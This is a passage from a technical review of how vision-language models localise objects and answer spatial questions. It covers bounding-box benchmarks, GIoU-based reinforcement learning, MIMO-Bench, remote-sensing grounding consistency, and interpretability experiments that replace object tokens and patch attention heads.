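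There is also direct evidence of format problems. All the models were told to give the left, top, right and bottom edges, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example published with the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote [0.791, 0.183, 0.049, 0.09] for a person in a baseball crowd. In the requested format, the box's right edge would be to the left of its left edge, but the numbers make sense as a left edge, top edge, width and height. Gemini 3 Flash placed a television on the far right of a room but wrote [0.0, 0.574, 0.638, 0.99], which puts the box on the right only if the vertical coordinate comes first, as in Gemini's usual format.

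These examples don't show how often such errors occurred. Gemini 3 Flash localised 70% of its right answers, so it can't have lost most of its boxes this way. But results from Hodan and colleagues, who used each model family's documented box format where there was one, suggest that the prompt matters. In their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.0% in average precision and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 44.5%, whereas in MultihopSpatial, Gemini-3-Pro localised a smaller share of its right answers than Qwen3-VL. The Gemini versions and the images differ, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the reversal.

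A better prompt probably would not have fixed the boxes from Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, since their successors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also drew very poor boxes in tests by Hodan and colleagues. If a model could choose among boxes already drawn on the image, it would not need to write coordinates.

### The InternVL results

InternVL-3.5 is useful for comparison because the same model can run with or without its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracy and joint scores in per cent.

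| InternVL-3.5 | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Joint score, thinking off | Joint score, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| 8B | 38.3 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 14B | 39.7 | 38.2 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| 38B | 40.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | 27.4 |

With thinking turned on, the 38B model localised the object correctly for 65% of its right answers, up from 24%, while its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. The 24% score therefore greatly understated the model's ability to locate objects. Thinking may have helped it follow the box instructions, for instance by converting its coordinates to the requested scale, but it may also have helped it examine the image more carefully.

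Lee and colleagues credit the image encoder, which grows from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, for the rise from 5.2% with the 8B model to 27.4% with the 38B model. Both figures come from thinking mode. With thinking off, the same 38B model scores 9.7%, slightly less than the 4B model, even with the 6-billion-parameter encoder. A larger encoder may be necessary for the improvement, but it isn't sufficient.

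Thinking mode doesn't always improve localisation. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 37.8% to 42.6% but lowered the share of correct answers that the model also localised from 82% to 67%. Researchers could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the gap in the same model depending on which mode they tested.

### What the 0.5 threshold hides

Average IoU shows that many failed boxes still overlapped the correct object. GPT-5.2-Thinking's boxes passed for 20% of its right answers, and the average IoU over all its right answers was 0.29. Even if every passing box were perfect, those boxes would contribute only 0.20 to that average. The failed boxes, which make up the other 80%, must contribute at least 0.09, so their own average is at least 0.11. Each failed box has an IoU below 0.5, so at least 23% of them must overlap the correct object.

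An average IoU of 0.29 could mean that most boxes were the right size but shifted by about half their width, or that a few were excellent and most missed completely. Publishing the IoU of every response would show which is true and let other researchers apply their own thresholds.

A more lenient version of the joint score accepts a box if its centre is inside the correct box. Under this version, Molmo2-8B rises from 35th place to 10th. This is strong evidence that it has some spatial understanding, because its boxes were often in the right place but had the wrong size or shape. Molmo models can also localise objects by pointing, so asking for a point might have been a fairer test.

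The joint score ranked most of the 37 models similarly under the stricter IoU threshold and the two looser rules. Only three models moved by five places or more under the centre rule, and two did when the IoU threshold was lowered to 0.25. The size of each model's gap could still depend on the rule.

### Rewarding the answer and the box

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on 6,791 further questions with boxes. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. Each response earned rewards for following the format, choosing the right answer and drawing a good box.

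The box reward uses generalised IoU (GIoU), which also takes account of the smallest rectangle that encloses both boxes. If U is the area the two boxes cover together and C is the area of that rectangle, then

GIoU = IoU − (C − U) / C

box reward = (GIoU + 1) / 2

If a predicted box is the right size, 200 pixels wide, but 100 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.33. The enclosing rectangle has no empty space, so GIoU is also 0.33 and the reward is 0.67. If the box is 400 pixels too far to the right, IoU is zero, but GIoU is −0.33 and the reward is 0.33. Moving the box closer would raise the reward even before the boxes overlap, so the model gets feedback on complete misses.

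Training raised accuracy from 37.8% to 62.9%, the joint score from 31.0% to 53.8% and average IoU from 69.9% to 72.6%. The share of right answers that the model also localised rose only from 82% to 86%. If that share had stayed at 82%, the higher accuracy alone would have raised the joint score to about 52%, so most of the joint score's gain came from choosing the right object more often.

A shorter training experiment separated the effects of the rewards. The table shows the results, in per cent, for ordinary training on correct responses and for two versions of reinforcement learning.

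| Training | Accuracy | Joint score | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 58.1 | 49.0 | 71.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 61.8 | 51.6 | 71.4 |
| Rewards for the answer and the box | 61.1 | 52.3 | 72.4 |

Adding the box reward raised the joint score by 0.7 points and lowered accuracy by the same amount. The boxes improved slightly, with no sign that learning to draw them improved the answers. But Qwen3-VL-4B already drew good boxes, so a model with a large gap might benefit more.

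The trained model also improved by 0.2 to 2.8 points on five other spatial benchmarks. It gained 25 points on MultihopSpatial, so much of what it learned was probably specific to that kind of question. As part of a robot control system, it completed an average of 3.98 tasks in a row on the CALVIN benchmark, up from 3.75 before training. Its success rate on the Libero robot benchmark rose from 35.8% to 40.0%.

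### Models released since

The published MultihopSpatial results cover only the original 37 models, so the leading models of late 2026 have no joint score. The box tests by Hodan and colleagues do include those models. The table shows average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, in per cent.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 61.0 | 3.8 Flash: 61.9 | 4 Carbon: 72.6 |
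| Claude | Opus 4.6: 1.3 | Opus 4.7: 18.8 | Opus 5.5: 69.0 |
| GPT | 5.4: 4.6 | 5.5: 25.2 | 6.1 Sol: 65.8 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-VL: 44.5 | Qwen3.6: 45.6 | Qwen3.8 Flash Next: 56.9 |

Lee and colleagues found that open models localised more reliably than proprietary ones, largely because Claude and GPT did so badly. That is no longer true of the newest models. Gemma 3 localised about 1% of its right answers in MultihopSpatial, while Gemma 4 localised 43.7%.

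Newer models are not always better, though. Qwen3.5 scored only 3.8%. Its boxes were shifted right by about 4% of the image width, but correcting the shift raised its score to just 8.6%. GPT-6 Astra returns several boxes for 10.2% of the descriptions that refer to a single object, so its score on a test that accepts one box could depend on which box the scoring program reads.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the closest boxes had an average IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct ones on more than 96% of the descriptions. These models can write usable boxes for objects they have identified. If they answered many MultihopSpatial questions correctly but put the boxes in the wrong place, an inability to write coordinates would be a much less likely explanation than it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

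## MIMO-Bench and remote sensing: right answers, wrong places and the reverse

MultihopSpatial's published scores show how often a right answer came with a wrong box, but not how often a wrong answer came with a right box. Two studies from October 2026 report both rates. One covers single objects in crowded scenes, and the other covers objects in aerial and satellite images.

### One object among dozens

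*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIMO-Bench, which has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about the properties of an object and 400 counting questions. Each property question identifies its target by a description, such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white". The descriptions have to be this detailed because the average target shares its picture with 47.7 other objects of the same category, whereas VSR allows only one cat per photograph. The 47.7 figure comes from an automatic detector, so it includes some errors and some objects that nobody would confuse with the target.

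On real photographs, people answered 89.3% of the property questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-5, answered 52.8% correctly. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 34.3%.

### Choosing a box or writing one

Mundra and colleagues asked six open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to locate the targets in two ways. In the box-choice version, four objects in the image have boxes around them and the model picks one. In the coordinate version, the image is unmarked and the model writes the coordinates of a box on a scale from 0 to 1000. The written box is correct if it overlaps the target more than it overlaps any other annotated object, so a loose box that would fail MultihopSpatial's 0.5 threshold can pass.

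Random guessing would be right 25% of the time among the four boxes and about 9% of the time among the annotated objects, of which a typical picture has 14. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model located the target when locating it was the only task. The last two columns show the results after the standard correction for guessing.

| Model | Box choice | Coordinates | Box choice, corrected | Coordinates, corrected |
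|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3 | 25.1 | 46 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 8.3 | 38 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 52.9 | 9.1 | 37 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.4 | 17.5 | 42 | 9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.4 | 15.3 | 39 | 7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 54.8 | 17.9 | 40 | 10 |

The correction only reduces the average difference between the two methods from 40 points to 33. But it assumes that a model either identifies the target or guesses at random among all the candidates, and a model may well be able to rule some out. Suppose it narrows 14 plants down to six and picks one of them at random. If it has to give coordinates, it would be right 17% of the time. In the box-choice version, if the three wrong boxes are a random selection of the other plants, on average only about one of them would be among those six. The model would then pick the target 54% of the time.

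Those two figures are close to the actual scores of InternVL3.5-8B, InternVL3-14B and InternVL3.5-14B. For these models, the two methods may measure the same ability. Mundra and colleagues also attribute much of the difference to the smaller number of candidates.

This can't explain Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which scored at chance with coordinates but above 50% with box choice. They probably had trouble with the coordinates themselves. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOCUS*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with boxes in pixels rather than on a 0-to-1000 scale, and report that it drew acceptable boxes for 84.4% of RefCOCO descriptions even before this training. MIMO-Bench's real photographs are about 2,500 pixels wide, so a model that writes pixel coordinates there would miss badly.

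The models also located the target and answered the question in a single response. The next table gives the four outcomes as percentages of all questions, and the gap calculated from them.

| Model and method | Both right | Only location right | Only answer right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, box choice | 32.6 | 35.8 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, coordinates | 14.5 | 9.9 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 70 |
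| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, box choice | 19.7 | 36.8 | 13.7 | 29.8 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coordinates | 2.6 | 3.2 | 34.5 | 59.7 | 93 |
| InternVL3-8B, box choice | 23.2 | 27.6 | 21.6 | 27.6 | 48 |
| InternVL3-8B, coordinates | 2.5 | 2.2 | 45.8 | 49.4 | 95 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, box choice | 18.9 | 33.5 | 15.6 | 32.0 | 45 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, coordinates | 6.0 | 8.6 | 30.2 | 55.3 | 83 |
| InternVL3-14B, box choice | 26.5 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 45 |
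| InternVL3-14B, coordinates | 6.3 | 4.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 89 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, box choice | 24.5 | 28.5 | 13.7 | 33.3 | 36 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, coordinates | 5.5 | 5.7 | 35.9 | 52.9 | 87 |

The average gap is 41% with box choice and 86% with coordinates, for the same models and questions. All six models more often had the right answer but the wrong place with coordinates, and the right place but the wrong answer with box choice.

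Having to answer at the same time explains little of the models' poor coordinates, since the share of targets they located rose by only 0.7 to 6.7 points when they didn't have to answer. In the box-choice format, drawing the four boxes on the image lowered answer accuracy by 2 to 8 points for all six models.

### The right place and the wrong answer

Mundra and colleagues compare accuracy when a model picks the right location with accuracy when it does not. They use the box-choice results for this because some models gave very few right locations when answering with coordinates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

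| Model | Location right | Location wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 40.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8 | 31.4 | 3.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 45.7 | 44.0 | 1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.1 | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 53.3 | 42.3 | 11.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 46.3 | 29.1 | 17.1 |

Even when it chose the right object, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well as if it had always given the most common answer. Three of the models also scored close to that baseline when they chose the wrong location, so language priors could explain many of the right answers in the wrong place. Neighbouring objects could explain others. If every pillow on a sofa is a throw pillow, a model can name the type correctly from the wrong pillow, but it may get the colour wrong. Across the models in the main test, answers about a pillow's type were wrong 26% of the time and answers about its colour 78%,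 although colours may also be harder to identify.

The true differences are probably larger, because some of the correct box choices were lucky guesses (15 to 34% by the guessing formula, depending on the model). Correcting for this would raise Qwen3-VL-8B's difference only from 6.9 to about 8 points.

Giving the model the location had a much larger effect. When Mundra and colleagues replaced the description with a box or outline around the target, accuracy rose for every model they tested, by 15.5 points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 39.2% to 64.7%, so it may often pick the right box but not use it to answer the question. Marking the target also removes the need to interpret a long description, so the gain may not come entirely from knowing the location. Even with the target marked, no model got above about 65%.

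This failure also occurs with relations between objects. In one example from *VISTAQA* (2026), a test that asks for an answer and an outline of the evidence, several models outlined a blue vehicle accurately but answered that it was to the right of a truck when it was ahead of the truck.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues found that models often attend to the right part of the image even when they answer wrongly. To test whether the models could make better use of that part, the researchers darkened the areas that received little attention and asked the questions again. Accuracy on questions about text in images rose by 4.6 to 6.5 points for the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models. LLaVA and InternVL also improved, but Qwen2.5-VL's attention determined which areas were darkened for them, so they may have benefited from another model's localisation.

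A model can also identify the relevant properties and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tested eight models on questions that compare two things. In one example, all eight described a frisbee as white and a dress as red, yet seven gave the wrong answer when asked directly to compare them. The models gave 1,679 wrong direct answers, and in 66.3% of these cases their own descriptions led to the right answer.

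The answer format also affects how often this kind of failure appears. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) asked models questions about driving scenes and had them identify which camera view contained the evidence. They chose the right view in 458 of 732 trials. Of those, they got 49 wrong when the question was multiple-choice and 149 wrong when they had to write the answer themselves.

### Boxes that support the answer

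A question about several objects needs a different check, because one accurate box is not enough. In *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's boxes support its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. The 15,027 questions cover whether a type of object is present (8,592), how many there are (4,275), and how the numbers of two types compare (2,160).

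The boxes cover an object if its centre lies inside any of them. Let n be the number of covered objects of the type in question. The support score s is 1 in these cases and 0 otherwise:

- **Presence:** the model answers "yes" and n ≥ 1, or "no" and n = 0.
- **Counting:** n equals the number in the answer.
- **Comparison:** the covered objects stand in the relation that the answer claims, such as more tennis courts than basketball courts.

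Suppose a model correctly answers "ten" for an image of ten storage tanks but draws boxes around only nine. The boxes would score well on an ordinary localisation test, but they don't support the answer. If the model answers "three" for an image of four aeroplanes and draws boxes around three of them, the boxes support a wrong answer.

With r = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the three measures over N questions are

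support, all answers = Σs / N

support, right answers = Σrs / Σr

joint success = Σrs / N

Guo and colleagues calculate these on 9,699 questions, leaving out the 5,328 presence questions whose correct answer is "no". Accuracy is calculated on all 15,027 questions. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy | Support, all answers | Support, right answers | Joint success | Joint success, counting |
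|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 60.1 | 35.4 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.5 | 58.9 | 92.8 | 44.0 | 21.7 |
| Kosmos-2 | 38.1 | 51.2 | 79.9 | 47.1 | 25.2 |
| GeoGround | 67.4 | 50.8 | 62.9 | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| Ferret-7B | 30.6 | 30.3 | 76.8 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 50.8 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5 | 80.1 | 94.4 | 63.8 | 50.7 |

GeoChat has the largest gap, with 50.8% of its right answers unsupported. But GeoChat and GeoGround gave their answers and boxes in response to separate prompts, and the prompt for the boxes didn't include the answer. The other models gave both in one response, which makes it easier to keep them consistent. Even so, 41% of InternVL3-8B's right answers were unsupported.

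By these scores, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B were about equally accurate on the 9,699 questions, at 69% and 68%. InternVL3-8B gave a right answer without support on 28% of the questions, compared with 4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3-8B gave a wrong answer with support on 10%, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 16%.

On counting questions alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes matched a wrong count about 22% of the time. Some of these matches may be coincidences, but they suggest that the model's count often depends on the same objects as its boxes. A correct count with matching boxes is weaker evidence of this, because two separate processes would also give matching results if both worked well.

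The support rules are lenient. A single box around the whole image covers every object, so it supports every right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes supported 92.8% of its right answers but matched only 6.3% of the objects at an IoU of 0.5 or more. An answer can also count as supported without any localisation, as when Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered "no" and covered no target on about a third of the presence questions.

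Kosmos-2 has the highest joint success on presence questions, at 90.8%, but this figure leaves out the 5,328 questions about absent objects. Its overall accuracy implies that it got almost none of those right, so it apparently answered "yes" whether or not the object was there.

### Small targets and similar objects

Tao and colleagues found that better localisation accompanied more accurate answers on V\*Bench's questions about small details. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about a property of an object and separately asked it to box the object. Its boxes had a higher average IoU when its answers were right, and its answers were least accurate when the box missed the object completely. Qwen3-VL-4B showed a similar pattern.

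Two experiments suggest that finding the object helps the model answer correctly, although the correlation could also partly reflect how hard each object is to see. Blacking out everything except the relevant objects, without enlarging them, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 79.6% to 85.9%. The gain was larger for questions about relative position (9.2 points) than for those about properties (4.4 points).

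Tao and colleagues then trained the model to find where a small crop came from in the full image, with a reward based on IoU. Its accuracy on V\*Bench rose to 87.4%, without any cropping or blacking out at test time. Training on crops that covered more than 10% of the image produced the best boxes on RefCOCO but raised V\*Bench accuracy only to 81.2%, so learning to find large objects more precisely did little for questions about small ones.

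Small targets are also harder to make out once the model has found them. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* gave models an enlarged crop of the relevant text along with the full image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 39% to 70% when the text filled less than 0.5% of the image, but only from 51% to 57% when it filled at least 5%. In a similar example from Tao and colleagues, their trained model attended to a multicoloured Apple logo but named only one colour.

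Looking in the right place matters more when an image contains similar objects, because a model that looks at the wrong one can give a plausible wrong answer. When Mundra and colleagues used an image generator to remove objects of the target's category outside a window around the target, the accuracy of five models rose by 7.9 points on average, though Qwen3-VL-8B did not improve. They also tested random crops of 512 by 512 pixels. Accuracy was 49.0% when the crop contained most of the target and 31.3% when it didn't, slightly below the score for always giving the most common answer.

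Models searching for small objects still sometimes answer correctly without locating the target. *CodeV* (2025) examined models that crop the image while they work on an answer, and found that many right answers came with crops that missed the target. It suggests that the models often guessed from the answer options. *FaithEyes* (2026) reports that only about half of right answers had at least one crop containing the target.

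But a strict overlap measure can exaggerate the problem. *LOCI* (2026), a system that also crops images, answered over 92% of V\*Bench questions correctly, but its crops found only about 69% of the annotated objects when judged against the benchmark's boxes. In one case, the benchmark had separate tight boxes for a ladder and a horse carriage, while *LOCI* made one wide crop that contained both. The crop failed the overlap test even though it showed everything needed to answer the question.

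Precise location also matters less when the difficulty is working out a relation. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) found that box quality correlated strongly with accuracy on perception questions but more weakly on questions that required further reasoning. VSR's captions probably belong with the second group, since their objects are easy to find and the relation is the hard part.

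## Deleting object tokens inside LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL

When a model answers correctly but gives a bad bounding box, the output doesn't show whether it failed to locate the object or located it but wrote the box badly. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (August 2026), Liu and colleagues erased an object's internal signals in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They then checked whether each model could still box the object and whether it could still judge the object's relation to another one.

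The images come from What'sUp, a set of staged photographs that GSR-Bench also used. Liu and colleagues kept 206 left/right images from Subset A and all 408 images from Subset B, which adds "in front of" and "behind". They drew a box and an outline around each of the two objects in all 614 images. The target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the object it is compared with.

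The models boxed the target object, boxed the reference object and chose the relation between them from four options, each in response to a separate prompt. The localisation score is the share of boxes that meet an IoU threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. What'sUp shows the same objects in different arrangements, so the relation is hard to guess from their names alone.

### Replacing an object's tokens

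Before the image tokens reached the language model, Liu and colleagues replaced every token that overlapped the target's outline with an average vector calculated from ImageNet photographs. The average resembles an ordinary image token but contains no information about the target. They repeated this with the outline shrunk or widened by one token, and with equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent.

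| Tokens replaced | Share of image | Localisation of that object | Relation accuracy | Relation accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | target 84.5, reference 86.6 | 96.1 | – |
| Target, shrunk outline | 2.2 | 84.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Target, widened outline | 6.7 | 2.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference, shrunk outline | 3.3 | 88.6 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
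| Reference | 6.5 | 25.6 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Reference, widened outline | 10.2 | 4.3 | 92.8 | 95.1 |

Replacing the target object's tokens made its predicted bounding boxes very inaccurate but lowered relation accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for replacing random tokens. Relation accuracy fell clearly below the random control only when surrounding tokens were also replaced.

The score of 19.6% is hard to interpret because it averages three thresholds. If no box passed at 0.7, as many as 59% could have passed at 0.5. The widened replacement gives a clearer result. Its average was 2.6%, so at most 7.7% of the target boxes passed at 0.5, yet 89.7% of the relations were correct. At least 82% of the images therefore had a correct relation but a failed target box, which makes the gap at least 91%. Qwen can evidently judge these relations without being able to box the target.

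The LLaVA results are much less informative. The smaller model's relation accuracy was already at chance (24.8%), so its stability afterwards is not evidence either way. The larger model's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 36.3% when the replacement covered the reference and its surroundings, a loss equal to a quarter of its margin over chance. Replacing random tokens lowered it to 39.1%.

The four-option format may explain LLaVA's low scores. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked two-option questions about What'sUp images, and the same two LLaVA models answered 85.4% and 88.9% correctly. In 72.6% of cases, the smaller model was right both before and after the objects swapped places, so it must have used their arrangement. Its chance-level score with four options is therefore poor evidence that it cannot judge relations. Repeating the token replacement with two options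 would make LLaVA a useful test case.

### What sets the edges of a box

The shrunk-outline result suggests that the localisation failures come from losing the object's edge, although Liu and colleagues attribute them to losing its interior. The outline covered about half of the target's tokens, all away from the edge, and replacing them left Qwen's localisation score unchanged.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, an earlier study by Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, explains why the edge matters. It used many of the same tools on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B, with photographs from COCO. The researchers copied randomly chosen tokens from inside an object into a ring around it. The models' boxes grew to match, even though the added tokens were jumbled and an eye might appear below a mouth. The researchers call this containerisation, meaning that the object's tokens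 mark out its extent and the box goes around them. Deleting a few tokens from the middle does not change that extent.

They also conclude that the arrangement of tokens inside the object hardly matters. That fits LLaVA-7B, whose localisation score stayed at 35.3% when they shuffled those tokens, but not InternVL, whose score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%.

Replacing all of an object's tokens harmed both naming and localisation in this study. When listing the picture's contents, InternVL included the object 83.3% of the time before the replacement and 33.2% afterwards.

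A relation question is easier in this respect because it names both objects. If Qwen can recognise the plate on the right of a table and the question asks about a mug and a plate, the mug is presumably on the left. Liu and colleagues replaced one object at a time in scenes with two main objects and little clutter, so the model could often have inferred the answer from the remaining object. Replacing both at once would show how much the remaining object helped.

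### Where the location survives

Erasing an object's tokens does not necessarily remove information about its location, because the featureless tokens that replace them are exactly where the object was. The surrounding tokens may also contain information about the object, because the encoder has already mixed information from different image patches.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* provides direct evidence of this mixing. The researchers trained probes to predict from an object's tokens whether the object was on the left, in the middle or on the right. When they applied the probes to background tokens, the predictions above and below each object matched the prediction for the object itself, forming vertical strips across the picture.

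They then tested whether Qwen2-VL-7B uses the strips. In simple pictures of three coloured squares, they replaced the left and right squares' tokens with tokens from a second picture, which kept the colours the same but switched the position information between sides. Replacing the squares' tokens alone did not reliably change the answer, but replacing them together with their strips did, and the same happened with composites of What'sUp photographs. A larger effect is unsurprising, because each strip covered a third of the picture and each square only 4 of the 144 tokens. But the background in the square pictures was plain, so its position information can only have come from the encoder.

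The information may spread even further than the strips. Song and colleagues made similar replacements in three other models, using pairs of pictures in which two objects had swapped positions. Moving all the image tokens from one picture to the other flipped 51 to 69% of the answers, averaged over layers, compared with 5 to 34% when they moved only the tokens in the objects' boxes and strips.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, found that the encoder largely settles the left/right layout. They left every pixel in place and reversed only the column part of each patch's position code, so that column w of W became

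w′ = W − 1 − w

Qwen then gave the same answer it gives for a mirror image of the photograph on 93.2% of left/right questions. Its ordinary answers matched the mirror-image answers on only 8.6%.

Part of this effect comes from scrambling the codes, since any change of answer counts as a flip when there are only two options. Across four models, rearrangements of the columns other than the mirror flipped 19 to 50% of answers when they preserved the order of the two objects and 60 to 74% when they reversed it. Among purely random rearrangements, the flip rate was 19 to 31 percentage points higher for those that reversed the order than for those that preserved it, so object order clearly matters too. Changing only the order in which the image tokens entered the language model altered fewer than 3% of Qwen2.5-VL's left/right answers.

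Liu and colleagues replaced tokens after the encoder had finished, so the remaining tokens still carried information about the layout. Their result shows that Qwen can judge a relation without the target's own tokens, but not that it can do so without information about the target's rough location. Removing the object from the encoder's input, as in the studies that edit photographs, also removes the information about it from neighbouring tokens. Liu and colleagues made such images by painting out the target, and used them to choose test items and compare attention heads.

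### From position to answer

Liu and colleagues also examined at which layers of the language model position and relation become readable. As in the work on LXMERT, they trained position probes. These predicted each image token's row and column from its vector. Accuracy peaked at layer 10 in Qwen, layer 14 in the smaller LLaVA and layer 12 in the larger one.

For the relation, they used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This shows which answer the model would favour at that point and needs no training. Qwen's accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose sharply after layer 19 and reached about 97% at the end.

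Position therefore becomes readable well before the answer, but this order doesn't prove that the answer depends on position. The probes decode the position of every token, including background tokens, without identifying which ones show the mug. The lens can also miss a relation that the model has already computed but not yet turned into an answer word.

Two other studies suggest what happens in between. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the activations for an object's name in the question contain a component that represents where the object is in the picture. The researchers isolated this component, which they call a spatial ID, by averaging out the information specific to each object.

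Song and colleagues changed these components directly by adding the difference between the typical components for "left" and "right" at the two names in the question, so that each object took on the other's position. This switched 75 to 94% of the answers at the most effective layer, depending on the model. The components distinguish only left, middle and right, or above, centre and below, and contain no object boundaries. The same method switched 54 to 87% of answers when the models received a written description of the scene, with no image in which to locate objects. This is good evidence that coarse positions can determine the answer.

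### Blocking attention to the object

In attention knockout, the object's tokens stay in place, but the tokens after the image, including the question, cannot attend to them. Liu and colleagues blocked this attention in four layers at a time, then in all layers. Qwen's localisation fell most when the blocked layers were between 16 and 23, while its relation accuracy also fell when several earlier groups of layers were blocked. Blocking it in every layer harmed both tasks strongly, and more than blocking attention to the same number of random tokens. In the larger LLaVA, localisation fell almost to zero and relation accuracy towards chance.

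This seems to conflict with the token replacement result, which showed little effect on Qwen's performance on relations. A possible explanation is that, in each layer, the average vectors take in information from image tokens that come before them, including some beside the object, and pass it to the question tokens. Knockout blocks that transfer. If this is right, the object's token positions still matter after their original contents are gone.

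### Shared and separate attention heads

To find out whether the two tasks use the same parts of the model, Liu and colleagues used activation patching on up to 50 pairs of images per model. One image in each pair contained the target and the other had it painted out. They ran the model on the second image but copied in the activations of a single attention head from the first, then measured how much of the lost performance this restored:

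mediation fraction = (L_without − L_patched) / (L_without − L_with)

L is the average negative log-probability of the correct output, so lower is better. If removing the target raises L from 0.5 to 2.0, and patching the head then lowers it to 1.4, patching has reversed 0.6 / 1.5 = 40% of the increase.

Only a few heads had much effect. The lists of the ten most important heads for localisation and for relations had three heads in common in the larger LLaVA and two in each of the other models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model has 784 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only 0.13 heads on average, which puts its overlap of two well above chance. But Qwen's top-50 lists had only three heads in common, which is what chance would produce. With so few image pairs, the order of the weaker heads may be mostly noise.

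Localisation appears to have more in common with naming than with relations. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, localisation and naming shared 20 of the top 50 heads in the smaller LLaVA and 15 in the larger. Localisation and relations shared 7 and 3, respectively. The studies used different images, so the comparison is rough.

The tasks share few heads, but they are not independent. When Liu and colleagues switched off the heads that mattered most for localisation, relation accuracy also dropped sharply. In the earlier study, switching off the most important naming heads also harmed localisation, which suggests that a model identifies an object before it works out the object's extent. A model may judge relations by identifying the objects without working out their extent.

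Liu and colleagues conclude that the models need to tie the target and the reference to rough positions, which they call object grounding, but do not need precise localisation. For Qwen on these simple scenes, the token replacement is good evidence that precise localisation is unnecessary. The evidence that grounding is necessary comes mainly from the knockout and from switching off heads, and both interventions could also harm the model in ways unrelated to location.

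### Training on coordinates

Practice at localising objects improves spatial answers, which may seem odd if precise localisation is unnecessary. In *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs*, Ranasinghe, Shukla and colleagues (2024) trained a model built like LLaVA on three tasks: giving the coordinates of a named object, reporting that a named object is absent, and describing what is at given coordinates. They tested it on 26,716 questions about pairs of objects in opposite halves of COCO photographs. The table compares its accuracy with LLaVA's, in per cent.

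| Questions | LLaVA | With coordinate training |
|---|---|---|
| Left/right, all | 55.1 | 69.5 |
| Correct answer "left" | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Correct answer "right" | 36.5 | 59.2 |
| Above/below, all | 58.9 | 65.4 |

The left/right gain may be smaller than it looks. The trained model's total is the average of its scores on the two answers, but LLaVA's total is 55.1%, while its two scores average 60.5%. If both models are compared by their averages, the gain is 9 points instead of 14. All of the gain came from questions whose answer was "right", so the training partly corrected a bias towards answering "left". The 6.5-point gain on above/below questions is harder to explain this way, because LLaVA was about equally accurate on both answers.

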